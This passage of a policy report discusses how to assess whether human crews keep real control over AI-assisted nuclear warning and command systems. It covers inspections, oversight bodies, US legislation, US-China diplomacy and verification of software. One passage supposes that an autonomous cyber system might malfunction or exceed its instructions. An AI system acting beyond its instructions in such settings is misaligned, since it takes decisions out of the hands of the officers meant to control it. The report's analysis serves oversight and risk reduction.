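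Seven years after the 2014 reviews, *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, was still tracking 247 detailed recommendations from them, along with 13 from a 2015 review of nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). Such a list keeps recommendations from being forgotten, but completing an action doesn't prove that it fixed the problem.

### Tests that people have no reason to game

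The crews at Minot skipped their checks on an ordinary working day. In an announced inspection they would probably have followed the checklist, and inspectors would have found nothing wrong. Assessors should therefore make some visits without notice and compare the results. In a hypothetical case where crews carry out a check 97% of the time in announced inspections and 60% of the time in surprise ones, the 37-point gap is a direct estimate of practical drift. With announced inspections alone, the figure could stay at 97% for ten years while crews did the check less and less often in their everyday work.

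Assessors can't arrive at a nuclear base entirely unannounced, because guards may use deadly force against intruders. A few people at the base must know they are coming, and those people must be from outside the unit being tested. Officers at Malmstrom could share answers to written tests because many of them were given the same questions, so assessors should draw each crew's cases at random from a large library.

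People also need to be able to practice without being penalized for mistakes. The Malmstrom inquiry found that the Air Force no longer separated training, in which officers learn from errors, from evaluation, in which errors count against them. Officers feared for their careers, so they hid their weaknesses instead of working on them. In an assessment of human control, only the crew and its trainers should see practice results, and commanders should punish only those who falsify results or leak test cases.

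Commanders cannot leave a crew on duty if it confirms most false warnings, but they can send it for more training without treating it as guilty of anything. The officers who failed the force-wide test in 2014 could retrain and take it again.

Even a well-designed measure can become unreliable once careers depend on it, which economists call Goodhart's law. If promotion depended on catching false warnings, officers could raise their scores by rejecting everything doubtful, including real attacks. The valid warnings in the drills would expose this. If commanders earned praise for a longer decision window, they could start timing it earlier. Assessors can also occasionally run a second test that doesn't affect careers. If scores on the two tests diverge, the official one has probably stopped measuring skill.

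Nuclear forces may already undergo too many assessments, which is the hardest objection to adding a new one. The internal review of 2014 found a "culture of excessive inspections", especially in the Air Force, where inspecting a single missile wing involved about 4,000 people. The extra inspections that followed Minot probably added to the fear of failure that later drove officers at Malmstrom to cheat. A programme to measure human control could do similar harm if commanders added it to the existing tests and inspections. In 2014, launch officers were taking three tests a month, or 36 a year. Replacing four of those with drills that included invalid orders would test the ability to withhold use while keeping the total at 36.

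## Who would carry out the assessments, and with what powers

Assessors who are both expert and independent are hard to find, because the people who best understand how a missile-warning crew works have usually served in one, and many still belong to the command that would be assessed. The arrangements proposed here draw on American and British bodies that already do parts of this work.

### What assessors would need

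Assessors need clearances for warning, planning and communications systems, and they need the original logs. If the command chose which logs to hand over, it could omit the most serious problems without saying anything false. A Pentagon software rule in force since 8 September 2026 is a partial precedent because it makes access to records a condition of approval for AI services. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, approved services must let designated officials audit and monitor their use. Teams must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to write or test software. The rule covers software development, not the use of software in a warning centre.

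The team also needs three kinds of expertise. Former warning officers can tell whether a false warning looks realistic. AI testers can find what has changed in a new software version, and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) can design drills that measure judgement and not just obedience. If the team had only one person in each field, a single resignation could stop the programme.

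Officers usually change posts every few years, so those serving at the end of a five-year decline may not have been there when it began. A core of long-serving civilians should keep the baseline, the old test cases and the reasons for past scores. They also need a budget that the command cannot cut after a bad report. They need the power to demand a written response by a fixed date, because otherwise the actions that an assessment scheme requires would only be suggestions.

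### Can a command judge its own loss of control?

Strategic Command is well placed to carry out the assessments itself. Its staff see the crews every day, already hold most of the data and could change a confusing display within weeks. Crews may also speak more freely to colleagues than to assessors from Washington.

One objection to letting a command assess its own crews is that a commander who reported failing crews would be reporting his own failure. Officers at Malmstrom cheated on tests when their careers depended on the scores. Even honest officers might not notice the decline. After relying on the same software for five years, the command's own staff might think it normal to open the sensor data for only 30% of tracks. They might also write test cases that resembled the errors they still noticed and leave out those they had stopped noticing.

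A command can therefore measure its own performance, but it should not certify the result. It could run the drills and score each function while outsiders kept the answers and the baseline, then rescored a random sample. Suppose the command has scored 60 functions and has been too generous on 10 of them. If outsiders rescore 12 functions chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the 10 is in the sample is:

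1 − (48/60 × 47/59 × … × 39/51) ≈ 0.91

If the command has scored only 3 functions too leniently, the chance falls to 49%. Sampling is a good way to detect habitually lenient scoring, but it could easily miss one badly judged function, so outsiders should always rescore the few functions where an error would be most dangerous.

### Four possible homes

| Who assesses | Access | Independence | Authority |
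|---|---|---|---|
| The operating command | Full, every day | None from its own commanders | Can correct a fault at once, or ignore it |
| A separate defence test office | Good, if the law guarantees it | Outside the command but under the same defence secretary | Can delay a new system if the law allows |
| An outside panel with clearances | Good during a review, poor afterwards | High, if members have no stake in the result | Can only advise |
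| A legislature's auditor | Broad in law, but slow for the most secret material | High | Can recommend and publish, but only the legislature can compel |

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the nearest American example of a separate test office. Congress created the post in 1983 so that someone other than the armed services would judge whether new weapons worked in realistic conditions. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, and a major weapon normally cannot go into full production until the director has reported on it. This gives the director leverage before a system is in wide use, but reliance on software may grow for years afterward.

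An outside panel, like the Kirkpatrick committee of the early 1990s, can ask whether the tests still make sense. It would be poorly suited to quarterly measurement, because its members have other jobs and it may disband after it reports.

GAO, Congress's auditor, is more durable but cannot examine everything closely. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) surveyed officials about ten AI uses in the Defense Department, which had reported 378. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This is a useful warning about the department, but the survey did not assess any individual crew.

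GAO also has limited power over whether its recommendations are carried out. The Pentagon agreed with both new ones but had not carried them out by 22 October. Eight days was hardly long enough to judge, but GAO was still waiting for action on older recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to say which organisations handle certain AI collaboration duties, and to make someone responsible for identifying its AI workforce and set a timetable for doing so.

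The test office would be best placed to do the regular assessments, provided that Congress protected its access and staff. The command would run the drills. An outside panel would review the methods every few years, and GAO would check whether the command had done what it promised. None of these bodies has enough access, independence and authority to do all of this work alone.

### The Federation of American Scientists proposal

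The most specific public proposal for the United States, a Federation of American Scientists memo on AI in nuclear command, relies on insiders. Five organisations would write a common framework for assessing risk: the Pentagon's nuclear deterrence and policy offices, Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and Strategic Command would then implement it.

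The CDAO and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior defence and energy officials endorse military requirements and approve trade-offs in the nuclear programme. They could be full members or attend a subcommittee. The second option would be quicker to arrange, because the council can create a subcommittee itself, whereas the council's full membership is set by law.

The proposal has clear strengths. It would bring in AI specialists while planners were still deciding what to buy, when dropping a bad idea costs least. People who know how nuclear forces operate would also help write the framework, and a common method would let officials compare one system with another.

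The memo's framework has a serious gap, though, as a way to detect erosion of human control. Strategic Command would be assessing systems it operates, the CDAO is responsible for speeding up AI adoption across the Pentagon, and DARPA develops some of the technology. All three have knowledge that assessors need, but none is well placed to announce that an AI tool has made its users worse at their jobs. The memo also deals mainly with decisions to integrate AI, which come before the slow changes in practice. Its framework would work better if an independent office repeated the tests each year and reported the results to the council.

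The CDAO may not have enough people for the role either. Its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan, 29 were unfinished in April. The working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because staff had other priorities. That month, the Pentagon also moved the CDAO down a level. According to GAO, it used to report to the deputy secretary and now reports to the official in charge of research and engineering.

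### What the United States has in place

The operational test office has lost people too. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He argued that some of its work was redundant or not required by law. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports a GAO finding that the wider Pentagon lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effect on readiness. The law requires the test office to exist but did not protect its staffing, so an assessment programme would need Congress to set a minimum budget or staff.

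#### Directive 3000.09

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that this does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. An operator could judge the situation, decide to deploy the weapon and let it operate on its own.

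Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its first operational use. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Under section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees of a waiver within 30 days, explain the reasons, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver should last. Basumallik and colleagues, of the Institute for Law & AI, point out that the Pentagon need not send another notice if it extends the waiver. Separately, the Pentagon must report on approvals and deployments each year until the end of 2029.

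These reports may show that someone skipped a review, but they cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so software that only labels missile tracks or ranks a president's options would probably never appear in them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. An annual review could help, but officials would review the policy's wording rather than test crews.

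#### The committee due to report in January 2027

Section 1535 of the same act ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By 31 January 2027 it must send Congress a report on advanced AI, including a strategy to preserve appropriate human decision-making.

Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the committee has the means to do this well. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, which could mean three or four meetings before its report is due, and its busy members may leave the work to subordinates with less power to settle disputes. As of 30 June 2026, no public information showed whether the committee had been set up by the April deadline, though the Pentagon did not have to announce it. After submitting its report, the committee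 continues until the end of 2027 with no further report required. It could use those months to order a first baseline of human control, but its mandate doesn't require it to.

The report will reach Congress just after Democrats take over the committees on 3 January. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House subcommittee on strategic forces, which oversees nuclear weapons, will have new leaders from both parties. When people leave, congressional committees can lose knowledge of a problem as easily as military staffs do.

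#### A test with a threshold of 500 users

Section 1533 is closer to a programme of assessment. It requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. But a "major" system must have at least 500 users in the department each year. A warning display with 80 trained operators would not qualify, and neither would a planning tool for a president and a dozen advisers. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. It is unclear how far the framework will apply to these smaller systems. For nuclear command, a threshold based on the possible consequences of an error would make much more sense than one based on the number of users.

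### The bills for fiscal 2027

The next defence act could fill some of these gaps, but on 3 December 2026 it was not yet law. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. In December, Senate leaders were preparing to attach a final version to a bill that would also keep the government open after 11 December, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. The provisions below come from the earlier House and Senate texts, and negotiators could still change or drop them.

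The House text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. These procedures would help assessors list in the register the post responsible for each function.

The Senate Armed Services Committee would go further and write the review of autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into law, with standards for human judgement and testing, a list of prohibited uses, and a central store of incident reports. It also wants a senior official to oversee an assessment of whether AI is weakening essential military skills. This assessment comes closer than anything else in the bills to measuring erosion of human control, but it would cover the whole department, and a single study could not show a trend. Congress could improve it by requiring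 that it include nuclear warning crews and be repeated every year.

National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes Section 917 of the Senate bill, which would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. The armed services already have their own testers, and a new command would learn faster if it had them too. The danger is that the command's test results could become the only ones, especially now that the independent test office is half its former size.

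### Britain and the other nuclear-armed states

Britain's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator is a useful model because its inspectors have clearances and, although they work inside the Ministry of Defence, do not answer to the people who operate the submarines and weapons. However, it deals with nuclear safety, chiefly preventing accidents with reactors and warheads, so a submarine could meet all its safety requirements even if the officers ashore could no longer question an AI summary.

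British rules on AI come from a different part of the ministry. JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires teams to manage the risks of an AI system throughout its life and makes senior officers in each main part of defence responsible for this. A joint inspection would be a sensible next step, because it would combine the nuclear regulator's independence with rules written for AI. Neither the regulator nor the part of the ministry behind the AI rules has published a test of whether nuclear staff can still catch a machine's error.

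France has an inspector of nuclear weapons, whose work supports the state's controls over its arsenal. It also has the separate chains of responsibility and reports to parliament that Berghofer described. These arrangements could accommodate assessments of human control, but no public evidence shows that the inspector examines how officers use AI.

Much less is known about the other four states. In Russia, a directorate of the defence ministry stores and maintains the warheads, and no outside body publishes assessments of how people control them. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, which has not described any independent check of this kind. India's government took its main nuclear weapons laboratory out of the civilian regulator's remit in 2000. Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division manages the arsenal and also screens the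 people who work with it, so the operator and the inspector largely belong to the same organisation. Any of these states may run good tests in secret, but outsiders cannot count such tests as evidence either way.

### How many people it would take

A hypothetical programme illustrates the scale of the work. Assessors spend 15 person-days on each of 60 functions a year and choose 10 for a deep review of 120 person-days each. Each assessor can do 200 days of this work a year.

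(60 × 15) + (10 × 120) = 900 + 1,200 = 2,100 person-days

2,100 / 200 = 10.5 people

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Person-days | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2,100 | 10.5 |
| 200 functions instead of 60 | 4,200 | 21 |
| 20 deep reviews instead of 10 | 3,300 | 16.5 |
| 60 days for each deep review instead of 120 | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| 5 days for each function instead of 15 | 1,500 | 7.5 |
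| 160 working days a year instead of 200 | 2,100 | 13.1 |

Deep reviews make up 57% of the original total, so the total depends heavily on their number and length. But the number of functions is probably the least certain figure. American NC3 alone has more than 200 systems, so the estimate of 60 functions holds only if few functions get a full entry in the register.

Drills would add 480 person-days a year if assessors tested ten crews every quarter and each of the 40 sessions took 12 person-days to prepare, run and discuss. Maintaining the library of test cases might take another 400, bringing the total to 2,980 person-days, or about 15 people. Adding another 25% for management, security and training would raise that to about 19 people. This estimate excludes the large paired exercise and the red team.

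Nineteen people is small compared with the staff of a nuclear command, but large compared with the offices that might supply them. Hegseth cut the test office to 46 people, so nineteen would be about two-fifths of its staff. The three people in the Responsible AI Division could provide 600 person-days a year, less than the 900 needed for routine reviews alone. At its full authorised strength of ten, the division would still fall just short of the original estimate, even without running any drills.

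Sampling could reduce the number of independent assessors needed. If the command scored all 60 functions and independent assessors rescored 12, the assessors' routine work would take 180 days instead of 900. Including the ten deep reviews, they would need about 7 people, not counting drills and management. The command would have to spend 900 days on its own scoring, so the state would need fewer independent staff but would not reduce the total work.

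### Secret reports and public summaries

Full results would have to be secret. A rival that learned that crews caught only 55% of false warnings at the end of a night shift, or which kind of false signal fooled them most often, would know when and how to deceive them. Exact decision times could help it plan a surprise attack.

Secrecy can protect commanders from embarrassment as well as protecting national security, and outsiders can't easily tell which is the reason for withholding a report. Britain's defence ministry published its nuclear regulator's annual reports for about a decade, then began withholding them on security grounds. If an assessment programme relies on a ministry's goodwill to make its findings public, the ministry may stop publication just when the findings get worse.

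The law should therefore require a classified report and a public summary every year. Section 1061 already uses a similar format for weapons waivers, with an unclassified notice to Congress and a classified annex if necessary. For human control, the summary could answer the same questions each time:

- How many functions did assessors examine, and how many reviews did they miss?
- Did anyone refuse them access to people, logs or systems?
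- How many cases needing action are open, and how many have passed their deadline?
- Did the tests, thresholds or baseline change?

None of these answers would reveal a crew's weakness or the design of a warning system. But a rival might infer from a sudden rise in open cases that something had gone wrong, so the summary should group cases together and appear some months after the tests. The delay would make the summary less useful for public debate, but cleared legislators would have the full report immediately and could demand action.

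Assessors should write both the classified report and the public summary. If the command wrote the summary, it could truthfully say that crews had met "all procedural requirements" in a year when they had confirmed nearly half of the false warnings. The command should be able to request cuts only on security grounds, and someone outside the command should rule on disputes. Legislators who have read the classified report can then check whether the summary gives a fair impression. They need a few cleared staff of their own for this, because a member of Congress with an hour in a secure reading room, like an officer with 20 seconds to check a label, has too little time to make an independent judgment.

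## Assessments between rival nuclear states

A nuclear-armed state has a direct interest in how well its rival's officers reject false warnings, because it would be the target if they failed. Suppose each of two rivals has a 0.1% chance per year of attacking the other by mistake. A war that either one started would devastate both, so each faces a total risk of about 0.2%. A state that halves its own chance of a mistake cuts the total only to 0.15%, and it can never get below 0.1% unless the rival improves too. (The numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with any confidence.)

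Knowing more about a rival could also reduce the pressure to copy it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that fear of being left behind may push a state to put more AI into its nuclear forces or to adopt a launch-on-warning policy. A state that was confident its rival kept people in control would have less reason to do either.

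Even an honest state would struggle to convince its rival that humans control its nuclear weapons. The best evidence consists of drill scores, logs and software settings, which the assessed state holds and keeps secret. Satellite photographs of a missile silo cannot show whether an officer opened the sensor data before confirming a warning. If a government announced that its crews caught 80% of false warnings, its rival could not verify the figure.

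States could still cooperate in four ways, listed here from the easiest to the hardest.

| Step | What a rival learns | What it can verify | How a state could deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| National self-assessment | That the state claims to test itself | Little beyond what the state publishes | Announce a review and ignore its results |
| Exchange of definitions and methods | What the state means by human control and how it says it measures it | Whether the terms are clear and the method could work | Describe a good test and use a worse one |
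| Declaration of functions that stay with people | Where the state says automation stops | Whether other evidence contradicts the declaration | Leave functions off the list, or automate them later |
| Reciprocal observation | How some crews behave in an exercise | What happens in front of the observers | Show its best crew on special equipment |

### Questions for a self-assessment

The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* gives states a ready-made list of questions. It covers AI together with cyber weapons, deepfakes, quantum technologies and other new tools, because their effects on nuclear decisions can combine. For each risk, the network recommends "guardrails", such as training or public pledges, and adds open-ended questions about how well the state applies them.

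Several of the questions are about human control. The network recommends regular assessments of automation bias, and asks whether a state has measurable indicators of over-reliance, such as behaviour patterns, decision outcomes or operator feedback. It also asks what would trigger a review of an automated decision. Other guardrails include manual fallbacks, realistic simulations and regular proficiency tests for operators.

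These questions are good, but they have no scale or pass mark. Many begin with "how comprehensively" or "how effectively", and a defence ministry could answer "very effectively" without having run any drills. Assessors could make the question about over-reliance much more useful by requiring the answer to include the share of injected false warnings that crews confirmed, alongside the baseline figure. A rival would still learn little from the news that a state had completed its self-assessment, but without one the state would have no tested methods to exchange.

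### Agreeing on what "human control" means

Su and colleagues found broad agreement that people should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states have not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight. Even the meaning of "NC3" differs between countries. In China the term refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems, whereas the American definition is much broader, so both governments could promise to keep AI out of NC3 and mean different systems.

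Tianjiao Jiang's proposal for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" is meant to prevent this. To be useful, the definition would have to settle whether an officer's silence can count as approval, and whether an officer has control when all the officer's evidence comes through the software.

Neither side could verify the other's answers, but a refusal to answer would be informative. If a government insisted on "human control" but would not say whether silence counted as approval, its rival would have good reason to ask what that government was hiding.

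Su and colleagues also suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. This may be easier than defining control, since a government can name what it fears in a rival's systems without describing its own. They recommend starting with concrete goals that states can reach soon, and using existing forums such as the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. One risk of modest goals is that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself, as War on the Rocks (2026) warns in an article on US-China talks.

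### Declaring what machines may not do

In September 2026, Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution each published proposals for limits that the United States and China could declare. Both belong to a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that has met since 2019. The Straits Times reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack could have only minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered the attack.

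Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposes protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals when he published them.

A rival could disprove such a declaration more easily than confirm it. A leaked manual or a budget line for an automatic attack tool might expose a false one, but finding no such evidence would prove very little. A state could also deceive through careful wording, for example by promising that AI would never "decide" to attack while letting software choose the target and the moment, so that a person would only have to tap a screen.

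Still, a public declaration would have some influence inside the state that made it. The state's assessors would have a list to check, and officials who wanted to automate a listed function would have to argue for breaking a promise. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes going further, with technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak is more dependable than a promise because engineers can test whether it works, though only the owner's engineers could test the real system.

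### Observing each other's officers

Rival states have agreed to share missile-warning data and to observe each other's military exercises, but such arrangements can fail when states most need them. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers monitored missile-warning data together at an air base in Colorado, in case computer faults at the turn of the millennium produced a false alarm. The following year, the two governments agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. For conventional forces, the Vienna Document commits European and North American states to invite observers to large exercises. Russia stopped supplying information about its forces under that agreement in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

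To assess human control, two states could jointly build a simulator with invented sensors, so that neither had to reveal its own. Each side would write half of the test cases, and officers from each would take the test while the other side watched. Observers could see whether the officers opened the underlying data and whether they hesitated to contradict the software.

The host could easily cheat by choosing which officers are tested. Suppose nine of its ten crews each catch 60% of false warnings and the tenth catches 95%. If the host sends the tenth, the observers will probably see it catch about 19 of 20 false warnings and greatly overestimate the other crews. Choosing a crew at random would usually correct this, but it would also expose the host's weakness, so the host would refuse. Even a typical crew would take more care in front of foreign officers than at the end of an ordinary night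 shift.

A poor result would therefore be more informative than a good one, unless the host wanted to look bad. If officers could not find the raw data, for example, observers would learn of a weakness that most states would try to hide.

### Software that changes after the inspectors leave

Inspectors might ask to examine the software itself. They could record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Any change to the file would almost certainly change the hash, so inspectors who returned a year later could tell whether the host was showing them the same file.

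Inspectors who checked a software file's hash on two visits could not tell whether the warning system had run that file between visits. The host could load another version an hour after they left and restore the original before they returned. It could also rig the computer that calculates the hash to display the expected result. It could even remove the need for an officer's approval without changing the hash, by changing a setting stored outside the file.

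Counting a rival's missiles is much easier than checking its software. A state needs months or years to build missiles, and satellites can often see the work, but it can load new software in minutes without leaving anything for satellites to photograph.

More frequent visits would help less than they seem to. Suppose inspectors arrive on four random days a year, and the host runs forbidden software on 30 days. The chance that at least one visit falls on a forbidden day is:

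1 − (335/365)⁴ ≈ 0.29

Even that figure holds only if the host cannot switch versions while the inspectors wait to enter. A state would be most tempted to run the forbidden version during a crisis, when it would also be least willing to admit inspectors. Continuous monitoring could address both problems, but it would require placing a rival's device inside the warning system. The host would reasonably fear that the device could leak data or give the rival a way into the system.

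### Why a state might exaggerate its automation

Arms inspectors usually look for what a state wants to hide. With nuclear automation, they also have to consider that a state might want its nuclear systems to appear more automated than they are. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) used three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable.

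Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They first read an ambiguous warning that did not mention nuclear use, then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the explicit threat, Vladimir Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if early-warning systems detected the NATO action.

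The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. Those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other explicit threat. In the automated group, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% in the other group. With about 400 people in each group, a rough 95% interval for this difference is 4 to 14 percentage points.

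Those figures do not apply to members of parliament, and they come from the most strongly worded version, which stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence for a second public sample of about 1,060 people and for 117 MPs, who each read both explicit threats. They report at least some evidence in all three experiments that automation made threats more credible or more effective, but call it "somewhat inconsistent". The case that automation would sway decision-makers is therefore plausible but not strong.

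The experiments also suggest that automating a threat might have few added drawbacks for the threatening state. Explicit nuclear threats made the public more fearful of Russia and more willing to raise defence spending than the ambiguous warning did. Automation did not significantly add to either effect, perhaps because both were already high. Members of the public thought an automated system more likely to cause an accident, but the MPs did not.

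Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that states may be tempted to build automated launch systems to coerce their adversaries. Bluffing would be cheaper than building a system, but the experiments do not show that bluffing would work. Both explicit versions told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version added that the system was switched on. The results therefore show how people respond to automation they have reason to believe is real.

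A state that wanted to exaggerate its automation could use an assessment to make the claim credible. It could leak a bad drill score, declare that nobody could stop a launch, or show observers a control room where officers had no means of intervening. Assessors therefore cannot assume that states always understate their automation, as a state seeking approval would, because a state trying to frighten its neighbours would overstate it. The bluff could also backfire if a rival believed it and automated its own forces in response.

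### US-China talks and the wider diplomacy

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to talk about AI risks, but their governments described the agreement differently. The US government, as quoted in War on the Rocks, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with an exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The Chinese government said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, and that AI "must be kept under human control". Neither the dialogue nor the channel included any means of enforcement or verification.

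The channel resembles Jiang's proposed military hotline, which one government could use to tell the other that an AI operation was accidental or unauthorised. The American-Soviet hotline of 1963 is an encouraging precedent, since Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. However, according to The Straits Times, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls after the balloon incident of February 2023. She expects Beijing to take days to agree on a response. If she is right, the channel could help explain a strange cyber operation afterwards but would be almost useless during a missile warning.

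On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The methods exchanged would concern new AI models, not the crews who use them.

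The leaders met on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China, in its account of the meeting, promised greater cooperation on AI. It is unclear whether their talks counted as the exchange due by November or whether officials held a separate session.

US and Chinese accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI differ. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

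Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons because it also covers conventional operations. But it is weaker in one way, since an officer who presses a button without understanding why is still "involved". It also does not specify whether raising the alert level of nuclear forces would count as a major operation.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin jointly promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that they set no deadline or format. That dialogue could cover human control of nuclear weapons, and it would include Russia, which is not part of the US-China talks.

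In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. It passed by a large majority, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The vote shows wide concern but creates no duty to assess human control, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. States could also make declarations at the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the most recent of which was due in spring 2026, but India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

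States give different reasons for supporting or resisting commitments. Su and colleagues found that states with and without nuclear weapons worry that AI could add vulnerabilities to NC3 or cause unintended escalation. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should stay under human control. But China also argues that safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that China has long resisted three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller.

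Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump accepts that AI has some dangers but told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation that could restrain AI. Nearly all of these objections would apply to a binding commitment with inspections, but most would not apply to an exchange of test methods, because it would not limit what either country could build.

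### Sharing methods but not results

Military planners have a serious objection to any exchange, because drill results would show a rival how to deceive their crews. No plausible gain in trust would justify sharing those results.

Sharing methods can also reveal secrets. If a state shared its library of false warnings and half of the cases involved sunlight on high cloud, a rival could guess that the state's satellites had trouble with sunlight. States should therefore exchange the design of the test but not the cases. They could describe how to mix valid and false warnings, how to keep the baseline fixed and how to run the drill without the machine, using only invented sensors in the examples.

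The best argument for exchanging tests is that doing so can make a state safer even if its rival lies about the scores. A rival that receives a better test, uses it secretly and retrains the crews that fail becomes less likely to attack by mistake. Exchanging scores, by contrast, is worth little unless each side believes the other's numbers.

In 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, publicly described the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. He could explain their purpose without revealing how to open one.

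A state could offer one further assurance without disclosing its results. Each year it could write down its scores, add a long random number so that nobody could guess the contents, and give its rival a hash of the combined text. If it released the scores and the random number ten years later, the rival could confirm that nobody had altered them. The hash would not prove that the scores were honest when the state recorded them, but a state that wanted to release false scores would have to prepare them ten years in advance.

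Planners might also worry that better tests would make a rival's forces more effective, since the drills reward crews for confirming real attacks as well as rejecting false ones. The concern is fair, but nuclear forces already train hard to act on valid warnings and orders, so the tests would probably do more to help crews reject false warnings, which would directly benefit the state that shared the method.
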